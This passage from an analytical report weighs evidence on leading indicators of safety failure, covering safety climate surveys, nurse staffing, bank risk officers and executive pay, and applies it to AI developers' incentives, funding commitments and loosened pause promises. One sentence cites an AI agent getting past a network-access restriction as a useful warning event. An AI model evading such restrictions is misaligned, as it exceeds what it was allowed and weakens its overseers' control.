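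In ten studies that counted injuries first, the correlation with later safety climate was −0.29. A poor survey score is therefore linked at least as strongly to past injuries as to later ones. Beus and colleagues considered the difference from the correlation in studies that measured climate first very small, and it may partly reflect the questions asked. On average, 28% of the questions in the studies that counted injuries first were about something other than climate, compared with 4% in the studies that measured climate first, and such questions tended to strengthen the correlation.

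The most common off-topic survey question was how dangerous the job is. Police officers and offshore drillers have risky jobs however well their employers manage safety, so their answers will seem to show a bad safety climate when they only show that the work is hazardous. This is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the indicator and the outcome. Similarly, the AI developer with the most capable models could have both the most anxious staff and the most incidents simply because it is exposed to the most risk.

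Employees' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries better than overall safety climate did, with a correlation of −0.30. It also predicted later injuries better than injuries predicted it. Predictions weakened the longer researchers followed sites. Follow-up averaged nine and a half months, and its length accounted for 39% of the variation between studies. A company that surveys its staff every two or three years would often be relying on outdated answers.

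Injury counts are also subject to reporting bias. An audit of American injury records suggested that employees fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing bonuses. Suppose a careless site has 100 injuries and its frightened workers report 30% of them, while a careful site has 50 and its workers report 90%. The records will show 30 injuries at the careless site and 45 at the careful one. Such under-reporting can hide a real link between climate and injuries, or even make it appear reversed.

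*How it safety climate formed* (He, 2019) cites Beus and colleagues among the evidence that safety climate is a "robust predictor" of safety outcomes. Researchers often find this link, but it is weak and runs in both directions. Alruqi's *Predicting Construction Safety Performance* describes the relationships between leading and lagging indicators as inconsistent. Neal and Griffin's five-year study (2006) suggests a reason. Climate affected people's motivation to work safely, which in turn affected their behaviour. Unsafe behaviour predicted accidents in the following year, but climate did not. An observer who can measure behaviour, such as how often people skip a review, may not need to rely on what they think of the company.

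### Survey scores at American nuclear plants

At a nuclear plant, as at Texas City, injuries to individual workers are a poor guide to the most serious failures. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) therefore used 11 measures of how well the plants themselves were running. It compared each site's average score on a 2010 safety culture survey with these measures for 2010 and again for 2011. The survey covered 2,876 people at 63 American sites, nearly the whole industry.

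The overall score had a statistically significant correlation with six of the measures in the same year and with seven the following year.

| Performance measure | Correlation with survey score, same year | Following year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Complaints made to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
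| Impurities in the plant's systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

The survey said nothing about accidents to workers in the same year, although it was related to unplanned shutdowns.

A correlation of −0.27 means that survey scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in the next year's shutdowns. With only 63 sites, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.02 to −0.49. The year's delay does not rule out reverse causation, because a plant that was doing badly in 2010 probably had discontented staff that year and was probably still doing badly in 2011. The study did not test whether survey scores improve a forecast based on a plant's previous performance, so it does not show that the survey adds anything to such a forecast.

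Some of the outcomes also depend on the judgement of NRC inspectors, who may be more likely to blame management at a plant with a poor reputation. Complaints to the NRC are particularly hard to interpret. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people complain to the regulator when they have lost confidence in the plant's own procedures. But a plant could also have few complaints because its workers are afraid to make them.

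The study also shows how easily a small sample can make indicators look more predictive than they are. The survey's nine scales, which covered matters such as training and willingness to raise concerns, together appeared to explain 20% of the variation in the following year's shutdowns. This fell to 6% after a standard correction for the number of scales. With nine indicators and only half a dozen AI developers, an analyst could fit any past pattern perfectly even if the indicators had no predictive value. Even 13 cases may be too few. In 2003 Mearns and colleagues studied 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found correlations between safety climate and accident rates that were in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

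### Nurse workload and patient deaths

Hospitals offer far more data, because they employ many nurses and patients die often enough for researchers to compare death rates. It is also easy to understand why staffing would matter, since a nurse with fewer patients has more time to notice that one of them is getting worse.

In 2002 Linda Aiken and colleagues published a study of 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. According to the University of Pennsylvania School of Nursing's *More Surgical Patients Die When Nurses’ Caseloads Increase*, each additional patient per nurse above four raised a surgical patient's risk of death by 7%. The increase compounds, so the risk was 31% higher at eight patients per nurse than at four.

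*Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2014) found almost the same effect in 300 hospitals. It used the records of 422,730 surgical patients and a survey that asked 26,516 nurses how many patients and nurses were on their ward during their last shift. Each additional patient per nurse raised the odds of death within 30 days by 6.8% (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 10.6%). Since 1.3% of the patients died, this amounts to about nine more deaths per 10,000 patients. An effect of this size matters a great deal to a health service but would be too small to notice on a single ward.

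The European result depends on statistical adjustment. When the researchers adjusted only for differences between countries, an additional patient per nurse raised the odds of death by 0.5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger effect appeared when they also adjusted for the patients' age, illnesses and type of surgery and for the hospital's size, technology and working environment. This would make sense if hospitals with sicker patients employ more nurses, because the patients' higher risk of death would hide the benefit of the extra nurses. But the adjusted result could still be wrong if the researchers measured poorly how sick the patients were.

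This study did not forecast anything either. The deaths occurred between 2007 and 2009, and the nurses answered the survey in 2009 and 2010. The study compared hospitals at roughly one time and assumed that their staffing had not changed much. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of research on safe staffing, notes that almost all of the 35 studies in an earlier review used this kind of data. Such data can show that understaffed hospitals have more deaths, but not that a hospital that loses nurses will have more deaths next year.

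How an indicator is defined can introduce confounding. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes* covers 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals. Those who received more than 90% of the nursing time they required had a 59% lower risk of death than the rest, a far larger effect than other studies have found. However, sicker patients require more nursing time, so they are more likely both to count as short of nursing and to die.

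Newer English studies follow the same wards over time, so permanent differences between wards cannot explain their results. *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service* (Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to compare deaths with the hours that staff worked on each ward each day. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff* applies a similar idea to 626,313 admissions. The risk of death rose by about 8% for each day of registered nurse understaffing in a patient's first five days.

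This is better evidence that staffing comes first, but the study counted a ward as understaffed when its staffing was below that ward's own average. A ward that was badly staffed all year would therefore appear normal on most days. For the same reason, a slow decline would never set off a trigger at an AI developer that compares its safety staff's workload only with last quarter's.

### What happened when laws changed the staffing ratio

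The most convincing way to test an indicator is to change it in some places and not others. Queensland, Australia, did this in July 2016 by setting minimum nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals. The rules required an average of at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and one for every seven at night on general medical and surgical wards. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared those hospitals with 28 that treated similar patients but were not subject to the rules.

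*RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) covered 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 two years after it. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11% at the hospitals with the new ratios. They rose by 7% at the comparison hospitals, though that rise could have been due to chance. Across the hospitals, having one fewer patient per nurse reduced the odds of death by 7%, which is very close to the estimates from Pennsylvania and Europe. The policy avoided an estimated 145 deaths.

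The government chose which hospitals had to comply rather than assigning them at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected later deaths. With only one measurement before the change and one after, nobody can check whether the groups were already diverging. The staffing figures came from a survey of nurses, which only 32% answered before the change and 27% after it. Of the 55 hospitals, 36 had enough answers for a reliable measure of staffing.

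The results were less encouraging for an earlier California law that limited the number of patients per nurse. Some hospitals already met the limit while others had to improve, and *The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) compared the two groups. Staffing improved at the hospitals that had fallen short, but patient outcomes there did not improve more than elsewhere. The journal version, *The effect of a hospital nurse staffing mandate on patient health outcomes* (2012), reaches the same conclusion.

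The conflict may come from the outcomes the researchers chose, the size of the staffing changes, or other differences between the two health systems. Another possible explanation is that some Californian hospitals met the ratio in ways that did little for patients, for instance by cutting support staff whose work had given nurses time to watch patients. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, because the ratio would have improved without the quality of care improving with it. There is strong evidence that nurse workload predicts deaths, and good but disputed evidence that forcing the ratio down prevents them.

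### The standing of a bank's risk managers

Banks provide the closest test of structure itself. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied about seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies. They built a risk management index from facts that the banks had disclosed, including:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, and whether that person was a senior executive
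- whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how much they earned relative to the chief executive
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with banking experience, and how often it met.

The items tend to go together, so the researchers combined what they had in common into a single score. During the financial crisis, banks that had scored high before it had fewer bad loans, better returns and lower "tail risk" (the average loss in a bank's share price on its worst trading days). From 1995 to 2010, a high score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

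Pay is a sensible measure of a risk officer's standing. A company can give a grand title to a risk officer it means to ignore, but it is less likely to pay that officer nearly as much as the head of trading. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines and found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. The usual measures of good governance had little relationship with performance, or even a negative one.

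The main doubt is whether weak risk management causes banks to take more risk. A bank whose directors want to take large risks may appoint a weak risk officer so that nobody gets in the way. The index would then reflect the bank's appetite for risk, and promoting the risk officer would change little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this partly by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a bank's appetite for risk could have changed at the same time as its index.

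An indicator can be a useful warning of failure whether or not it contributes to failure. But causation matters a great deal to a regulator who plans to require every company to have a senior risk officer, because careless companies will then appoint one too, and having one will no longer distinguish them from careful ones.

Both bank studies also depend heavily on one crisis. Seventy banks that meet the same collapse in house prices are not independent tests, since a bank might have survived because its managers understood risk or because it happened to lend in the right places. Different factors may determine which banks fail in the next crisis.

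### Pay that tied bank chiefs to their shareholders

Many people blamed the financial crisis on pay that let bankers profit from risks others bore. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) tested this on nearly 100 large American banks. They measured how closely each chief executive's wealth followed the share price in 2006, and how much of their pay came as bonuses and share options. They compared these measures with the banks' share returns and profits during the crisis.

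Banks whose chief executives' interests were better aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crash, and there was some evidence that they did worse. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or granted more options did no worse. The chief executives did not sell their shares because they expected the crash. The typical chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, and many lost a great deal of money.

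Incentives could still do harm despite this result. Shareholders keep the profits from a successful gamble, while depositors, creditors and taxpayers bear part of the loss from a failed one. A chief executive who faithfully serves shareholders may therefore take more risk than the public would want. The study tested alignment with shareholders, but a safety indicator has to measure whether pay depends on controlling the hazard.

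Other researchers question how much the executives lost overall. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively in bonuses and share sales since 2000. An observer who counts only the shares an executive still holds can therefore overlook what the executive has already earned from the same risks, although two banks are too few to show that such payments predict failure.

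Confounding is also a problem. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday's Heroes*, argued that risky financial firms may pay more because managers want compensation for holding shares that could become worthless. High pay would then precede losses even if it had not caused anyone to take risks. The case for watching incentives at AI developers therefore has to rest on the specific terms of the pay rather than on its amount or the number of shares executives hold.

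### Ratings that combine everything into one score

Commercial rating firms sell scores for how well a company is governed, typically based on dozens of facts about its board, pay and voting rules. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested whether the scores of several such firms predicted later outcomes at American listed companies, including corrections to their accounts, shareholder lawsuits, profits and share prices. The scores predicted these outcomes too weakly and imprecisely to support the rating firms' claims.

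Rating firms do not agree about what they are measuring. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared six firms that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. The average correlation between their governance scores was only about 0.3. An investor could therefore judge the same company well or badly governed, depending on which rating they bought.

Composite scores can work better when the people who produce them can see inside the company. In *Predicting Bank Failures*, Cole and Gunther (1998) compared how well bank failures were predicted by examiners' confidential ratings, the forerunners of today's CAMELS scores, and by a statistical model that used only the banks' published accounts. The ratings were useful when the examination was recent, but once they were more than two quarters old, the model usually identified the banks that would fail more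 accurately.

Inside access therefore gave the examiners useful information, but it soon went out of date. A yearly grade for an AI developer would probably become outdated even faster, because a developer can train and release several models in a year.

### Do minor accidents predict major ones?

All these studies except the bank ones measured outcomes that happen fairly often, such as injuries, shutdowns and the deaths of individual patients. API's pyramid of indicators is based on the assumption that frequent events warn of rare catastrophes. People have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published his accident triangle. From a study of more than 75,000 accident reports, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. He inferred that a company which reduced its minor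 accidents would also have fewer major ones.

The idea is attractive because minor accidents are common enough to count. In 1966 Frank Bird examined 1.7 million reports from almost 300 companies and found a similar pattern with different ratios. For each serious injury there were 10 minor ones, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. Supporters can reasonably argue that a workplace with many near misses probably has weak controls, which should be corrected before someone dies.

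The exact ratios have not held up, and nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his original files are lost. British data from the mid-1990s showed 207 major and 2,754 minor injuries for each death, while a study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. The ratio evidently depends on the hazard, since entering a tank that contains no oxygen is much more likely to kill someone than tripping in a corridor.

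The inference from the ratio is a more serious flaw. Even if every industry had exactly 300 harmless accidents for each major one, preventing the harmless ones would not necessarily prevent the major one. Suppose a plant has 950 slips and 50 small gas leaks a year. Each slip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and each leak has a 1 in 100 chance of becoming a fatal disaster. The plant can expect about 0.6 fatal events a year, most of them from leaks. If managers halve the slips while the leaks double, minor events fall from 1,000 to 575 a year, but expected fatal events rise by about three-quarters.

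In the oil and gas industry, concentrating on minor accidents may have drawn attention away from rarer and more serious risks. Anderson and Denkl argued in a 2010 paper that it had. Minor accidents had fallen substantially, but deaths had stopped falling five to eight years earlier.

Research has not settled whether safety climate surveys predict serious injuries or only minor ones. The correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.26 in studies that included minor injuries and −0.08 in studies that counted only injuries serious enough for employers to report to the American workplace regulator. The second figure comes from two studies with a combined sample of 50, so chance could easily account for the difference.

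A frequent event can indicate the risk of a catastrophe if the same failure of control causes both, as with small and large leaks. At an AI developer, an agent that gets past a restriction on its network access without doing harm is a useful warning, because the same restriction would have to hold when the agent could do harm. People also have to be willing to report these events, and nobody's bonus should depend on how few there are.

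### Which indicators have the strongest record?

Some of the studies are more demanding tests than others. The table compares them by whether researchers measured the indicator before the outcome, whether anyone changed the indicator in some places and not others, and how close the outcome was to a catastrophe.

| Indicator | Measured first? | Changed by a policy? | Outcome | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
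| Safety climate surveys | In some studies | No | Injuries, reactor shutdowns | Weak link that runs both ways |
| Nurse workload | In the newer studies | Yes, in Queensland and California | Deaths of individual patients | Consistent link, but the two policies had different results |
| Rank and independence of risk managers | Yes | No | Heavy losses in a banking crisis | Good, but mostly from one crisis |
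| Chief executive's alignment with shareholders | Yes | No | Heavy losses in a banking crisis | No benefit, possibly some harm |
| Commercial governance ratings | Yes | No | Lawsuits, corrected accounts, poor returns | Very weak |
| Bank examiners' ratings | Yes | No | Bank failure | Useful for about six months |

Workload has the best statistical support, and the rank of the risk function is the most relevant to an AI developer's structure. Both measure whether specific people have the time or standing to control a specific hazard. The general ratings, which did worst, combine many features of a company, whether or not they relate to the outcome. Employees' opinions fall in between, and the most useful ones are about something specific, their managers' commitment.

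None of these results gives a number that can be transferred to AI. A safety researcher who has to review eight models instead of four may miss more problems, but nobody knows whether the risk rises by 7%, by 70% or not at all until the researcher has to take a shortcut to meet a deadline. Developers can reasonably borrow the direction of the effect and the kind of measure, but they will have to set their own thresholds.

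Even a strong indicator would produce many false alarms. Suppose 1% of companies have a serious failure in a given year, and a bad score doubles the risk to 2%. That would be a larger effect than almost any in these studies, yet 98 out of 100 companies with a bad score would have no serious failure that year. Such a score can justify an inspection or an extra review, which does little harm if the alarm is false. It would be weak grounds for closing a company down or for leaving a company with a good score alone.

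## Which incentives at an AI developer suggest that safety will lose to speed?

Staff and executives at an AI developer gain from a release almost at once, through sales, a higher share price and the next round of funding. If the release eventually contributes to a disaster, the harm comes later and falls largely on people outside the company. Outsiders cannot observe how a manager weighs the gain against the possible harm, but they can sometimes read pay terms, funding contracts and the company's promises about when it will stop.

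### Why owners can profit from a risk that costs everyone more

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed that people who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it.

In an illustration with invented figures, a company worth $1,000 billion can release a model now or test it for another three months. Releasing now earns the owners an extra $20 billion but adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $5,000 billion, including the loss of the whole company.

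| Who | Gain from releasing now | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss at 1% | Net result | Added risk above which waiting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including the owners | $20bn | $5,000bn | $50bn | −$30bn | 0.4% |
| The owners | $20bn | $1,000bn | $10bn | +$10bn | 2% |
| An employee with $10m of shares | $200,000 | $10m | $100,000 | +$100,000 | 2% |
| The same employee, who sells half the shares after the release and before the disaster | $200,000 | $5m | $50,000 | +$150,000 | 4% |

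If the added risk is between 0.4% and 2%, the owners profit from a release that leaves people as a whole worse off. If the employee can sell half the shares in time, they can accept twice as much risk and still profit.

The cap on losses matters only when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth $1 trillion has far more to lose from smaller accidents than a start-up with the same model. For larger accidents, insurance could narrow the gap between the harm and the developer's losses, because an insurer would charge more for a riskier release and the developer would pay part of the cost before any accident. But Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has told investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic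 AI Incident*.

The calculation shows only the direction of the financial incentive. It leaves out conscience, reputation and the fact that employees would live through the disaster too.

### How much of the pay is equity, and when can people sell it?

Before Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it had to publish unusually detailed information about pay. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a draft filing confidentially in June. The public therefore cannot compare OpenAI's pay terms with Anthropic's.

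Anthropic's outstanding share options were worth $98.2 billion at the end of June, after subtracting what holders would have to pay for the shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Holders can buy at an average of $2.89 a share, while the shares listed at $83. Options with a purchase price this far below the market price behave almost like ordinary shares, since a 10% fall from $83 would cut their value by slightly more than 10%. Someone with an option to buy at $83 would gain from any rise above that price but lose nothing further from a fall below it, which makes a gamble more attractive. The options that a developer grants after listing may therefore deserve more attention than older ones worth far more.

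Most of the chief executive's pay is also equity. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, about $13.3 million of it in shares and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. The award included 1,717,000 stock units, each a promise of one share. Anthropic valued them at $9.26 million when it granted them, and at the listing price they would be worth about $143 million. To keep them, Amodei had to stay at the company and the listing had to go ahead, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and neither condition depended on a safety result.

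Private companies often make stock units conditional on a listing so that employees do not owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell. The condition is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's directors wanted to reward speed. It still gave people who decide on releases a personal reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing.

Overseers' pay also matters, because overseers paid in shares lose money when the share price falls. Financial Express reported that, under a policy adopted in September 2026, Anthropic's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in shares. The chair of the trust that elects most of the board receives a fixed fee, which does not fall with the share price.

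Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the co-founders and largest holders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. Many can sell a further 35% once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, which gives them a reason to want good news just before then. People who have to hold their shares for longer bear more of any later loss.

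A major release shortly before a date when staff can sell shares is weak evidence of haste by itself. If staff can sell four times a year, the 30-day periods before each sale cover about a third of the year. An observer who flags every major release in those periods would flag about two of a company's six releases that year by chance.

Share sales can also give employees a common interest in avoiding disruption to the company's business. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. The dismissal had put at risk a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They had other reasons too, including loyalty to Altman and anger at the board's refusal to explain its decision, and it is unclear how much the money influenced them.

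Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80% of their shares to philanthropy, though they can revoke the pledge. The pledge weakens their personal financial motive, but founders who plan to give shares away still want them to be valuable. The record of bank chief executives in the financial crisis also suggests that large shareholdings do not guarantee caution.

### Do bonuses reward launches or safety?

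AI developers publish very little about how they decide bonuses and promotions below the top level. BP had useful process safety figures at Texas City but left them out of the bonus plan. An inspector at an AI developer should therefore ask whose pay falls when a safety review is late, and who decides whether it was late.

When a developer keeps its pay terms secret, observers can get partial evidence of its incentives from its release schedules. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Testing could be both shorter and more efficient, so an observer would also need to know whether the shorter tests still found the problems that had previously taken months to find.

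Microsoft made the best-known recent attempt to tie executives' pay to managing a hazard. In April 2024 a US government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read officials' email. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each leader's annual bonus. Financial results determined another part of the bonus, and most of the leaders' pay came in shares, so security affected only a small fraction of the total. That year the chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller bonus and received $5.2 million, about half of what he was due, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million.

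Microsoft has since reported progress on many security tasks, such as removing hundreds of thousands of unused applications that attackers might have exploited. But in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software, after an earlier fix proved incomplete. Neither fact shows whether the pay rule improved security, because Microsoft changed many other things at the same time and the number of attacks also depends on the attackers. The scheme is a useful model for drafting such a rule, but there is almost no evidence yet on whether the rule works.

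### Contracts that assume growth

A developer that must keep raising money or increasing its sales has less freedom to delay. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, and a year at that rate, about $68 billion, would not quite cover those payments. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* adds that Anthropic may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements without fixed amounts. Its contracts with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

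Anthropic has enough money for the near term. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected about $79.4 billion from the listing. Even without any revenue, these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, though the company also has salaries and other bills to pay. The pressure comes from the remaining $826 billion in later commitments, which only a much larger business could afford. A pause in training would cost less than these totals suggest, because the company could use the idle computers to serve customers.

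Investors can also set deadlines. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete a corporate restructuring by the end of the year. OpenAI did so in October. That deadline did not concern model safety, but a similar clause tied to a model's release would be a serious warning sign.

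Preparing for a stock market listing adds another deadline, and a developer's reasons for postponing the listing can be hard to establish. Altman said in September 2026 that listing OpenAI would be "ill-advised" given everything happening with safety, but in June Dina (2026) had reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that he was holding out for a higher valuation. Both reasons may have influenced the decision. The delay also left OpenAI dependent on private investors, and by November it was racing to raise more money from them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*.

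Once a company has listed, investors compare its results every quarter. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from roughly 140% to 47%. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so public shareholders cannot force a change of course. But a falling share price would reduce employees' wealth and make it harder to raise money.

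Anthropic's own strategy is a further source of pressure, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he writes that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Yet the filing includes 93 pages of risks, and David Hsu of the Wharton business school told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Because a prospectus is both a sales document and a defence against lawsuits, its optimism and warnings reveal little about what managers will do when a release is late, and its figures and contract terms are better evidence.

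### When a developer rewrites its promise to stop

The earlier calculation changes if a rival will release a similar model whatever the company does. Suppose waiting then removes only 0.2 percentage points of the 1% risk. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but cost the company $20 billion, so even a public-spirited director might vote to release. But much of that $20 billion could be business that would go to the rival instead, which is no loss to society. And if the rival's directors reason the same way, both companies release and the full risk remains.

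Anthropic used a similar argument to change its best-known safety promise. In 2023 it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and promised to pause the training of more powerful models whenever it could not meet the policy's safety requirements for them. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

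Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the exception central. It separated the measures Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic would still delay development if it believed it had a significant lead and the risk of catastrophe was serious, but it no longer promised to stop if a competitor was level or ahead. It replaced the old commitment with regular reports on the risks of its models, reviewed externally in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals against which it would grade its own progress.

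Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped could no longer do useful safety research. Its tests had also been less decisive than it had hoped, and often left unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had done little and that one company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping its own training would not help anyone if competitors continued.

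A rigid promise can also distort the tests it depends on. If a positive result would stop the company's most valuable project, everyone involved has a reason to interpret an unclear result as negative. A softer rule reduces that temptation and may produce more honest reports.

Critics reply that a promise to pause is useful because it binds a developer when pausing would set it back. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. This is the drift that Rasmussen described, except that the boundary itself is now negotiable. The new condition also has a logical weakness, because at most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race nobody has one, and a company that is ahead decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

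The content of the change is better evidence of competitive pressure than its timing, because Anthropic gave its competitors' conduct as a reason. Anthropic made the change twelve days after announcing $30 billion of new investment, but this is weak evidence because the company raises money so often that many of its decisions will fall close to a funding round.

Other developers had already written similar conditions. OpenAI's 2023 framework had none, but the April 2025 version allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted them too. In the same month, Meta promised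 to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" threshold if it could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might never reach it.

Four competitors adopted such conditions, so the conditions are better evidence of pressure on the industry than of which company is the least safe. A loosened promise would be stronger evidence about a particular developer if it came just as one of that developer's models approached the relevant threshold.

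### Can revenue pay for safety?

Commercial success may also make a developer safer, because revenue pays for safety researchers and the computers they need, and a company with plenty of cash can afford to delay a release. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that the new money strengthened Anthropic's resolve to take as long as safety required, and that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic's cash makes this more credible than it would be from a developer short of money. But it is a chief executive's promise that doesn't specify what would trigger a delay, and Anthropic had rewritten a more specific promise nine months earlier.

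Customers can also punish failures by spending less. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it warned investors that large customers could reduce or stop their spending, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's warning that after an incident it might have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could harm the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives developers a reason to care about one another's safety, but even a careful company may be harmed by another developer's accident.

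Customers mostly leave a developer over problems they notice, such as leaked data or models that are worse than a rival's. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to OpenAI's impressive new one. Customers have much less reason to pay for tests that protect strangers from a rare catastrophe. Commercial pressure is therefore likely to favour reliability and data security, and can work against lengthy tests for dangerous capabilities.

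### Three indicators to watch

The table lists proposed indicators for pay, funding and promises. Their thresholds are untested starting points. On the funding measure, Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 were about 1.9 times its commitments for the next 12 months.

| Indicator | Data source | Proposed trigger and action | Innocent explanation | Way to game it |
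|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of executives' bonuses that depends on safety results, and any award that depends on a release or listing | Annual pay reports of listed companies; pay committee records at private ones | Less than 20% depends on safety, or any award depends on a release or listing: the pay committee's chair changes the terms before the next awards | A young company pays in shares to save cash, or adds a listing condition for tax reasons | Choose safety targets that executives are certain to meet |
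| Cash and short-term investments divided by commitments due within 12 months | Prospectuses and quarterly accounts; lenders' reports at private companies | Below 1: before the next major release, the finance chief shows the board how the company would pay for a three-month delay | Customers have already signed contracts that will cover the payments | Move commitments into arrangements without fixed amounts, which the total leaves out |
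| Promises to pause that the developer has removed, or made dependent on rivals, since the last version of its safety framework | Archived versions, compared line by line by an outside reviewer | One such change: the board's chair publishes the reasons and the latest relevant test results before it takes effect | The old rule was unworkable, or better tests have replaced it | Make only vague promises, or keep the wording and interpret the threshold more generously |

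## What do the number, turnover and workload of safety staff reveal?

A developer with too few people to test its models can release a dangerous one even if its executives have no financial reason to hurry. Staffing is easier to measure than motives because a company's personnel, computing and project records already contain most of the figures. Outsiders see much less of this information, mostly the names of people who leave. The table defines seven candidate measures.

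| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad value could mean |
|---|---|---|
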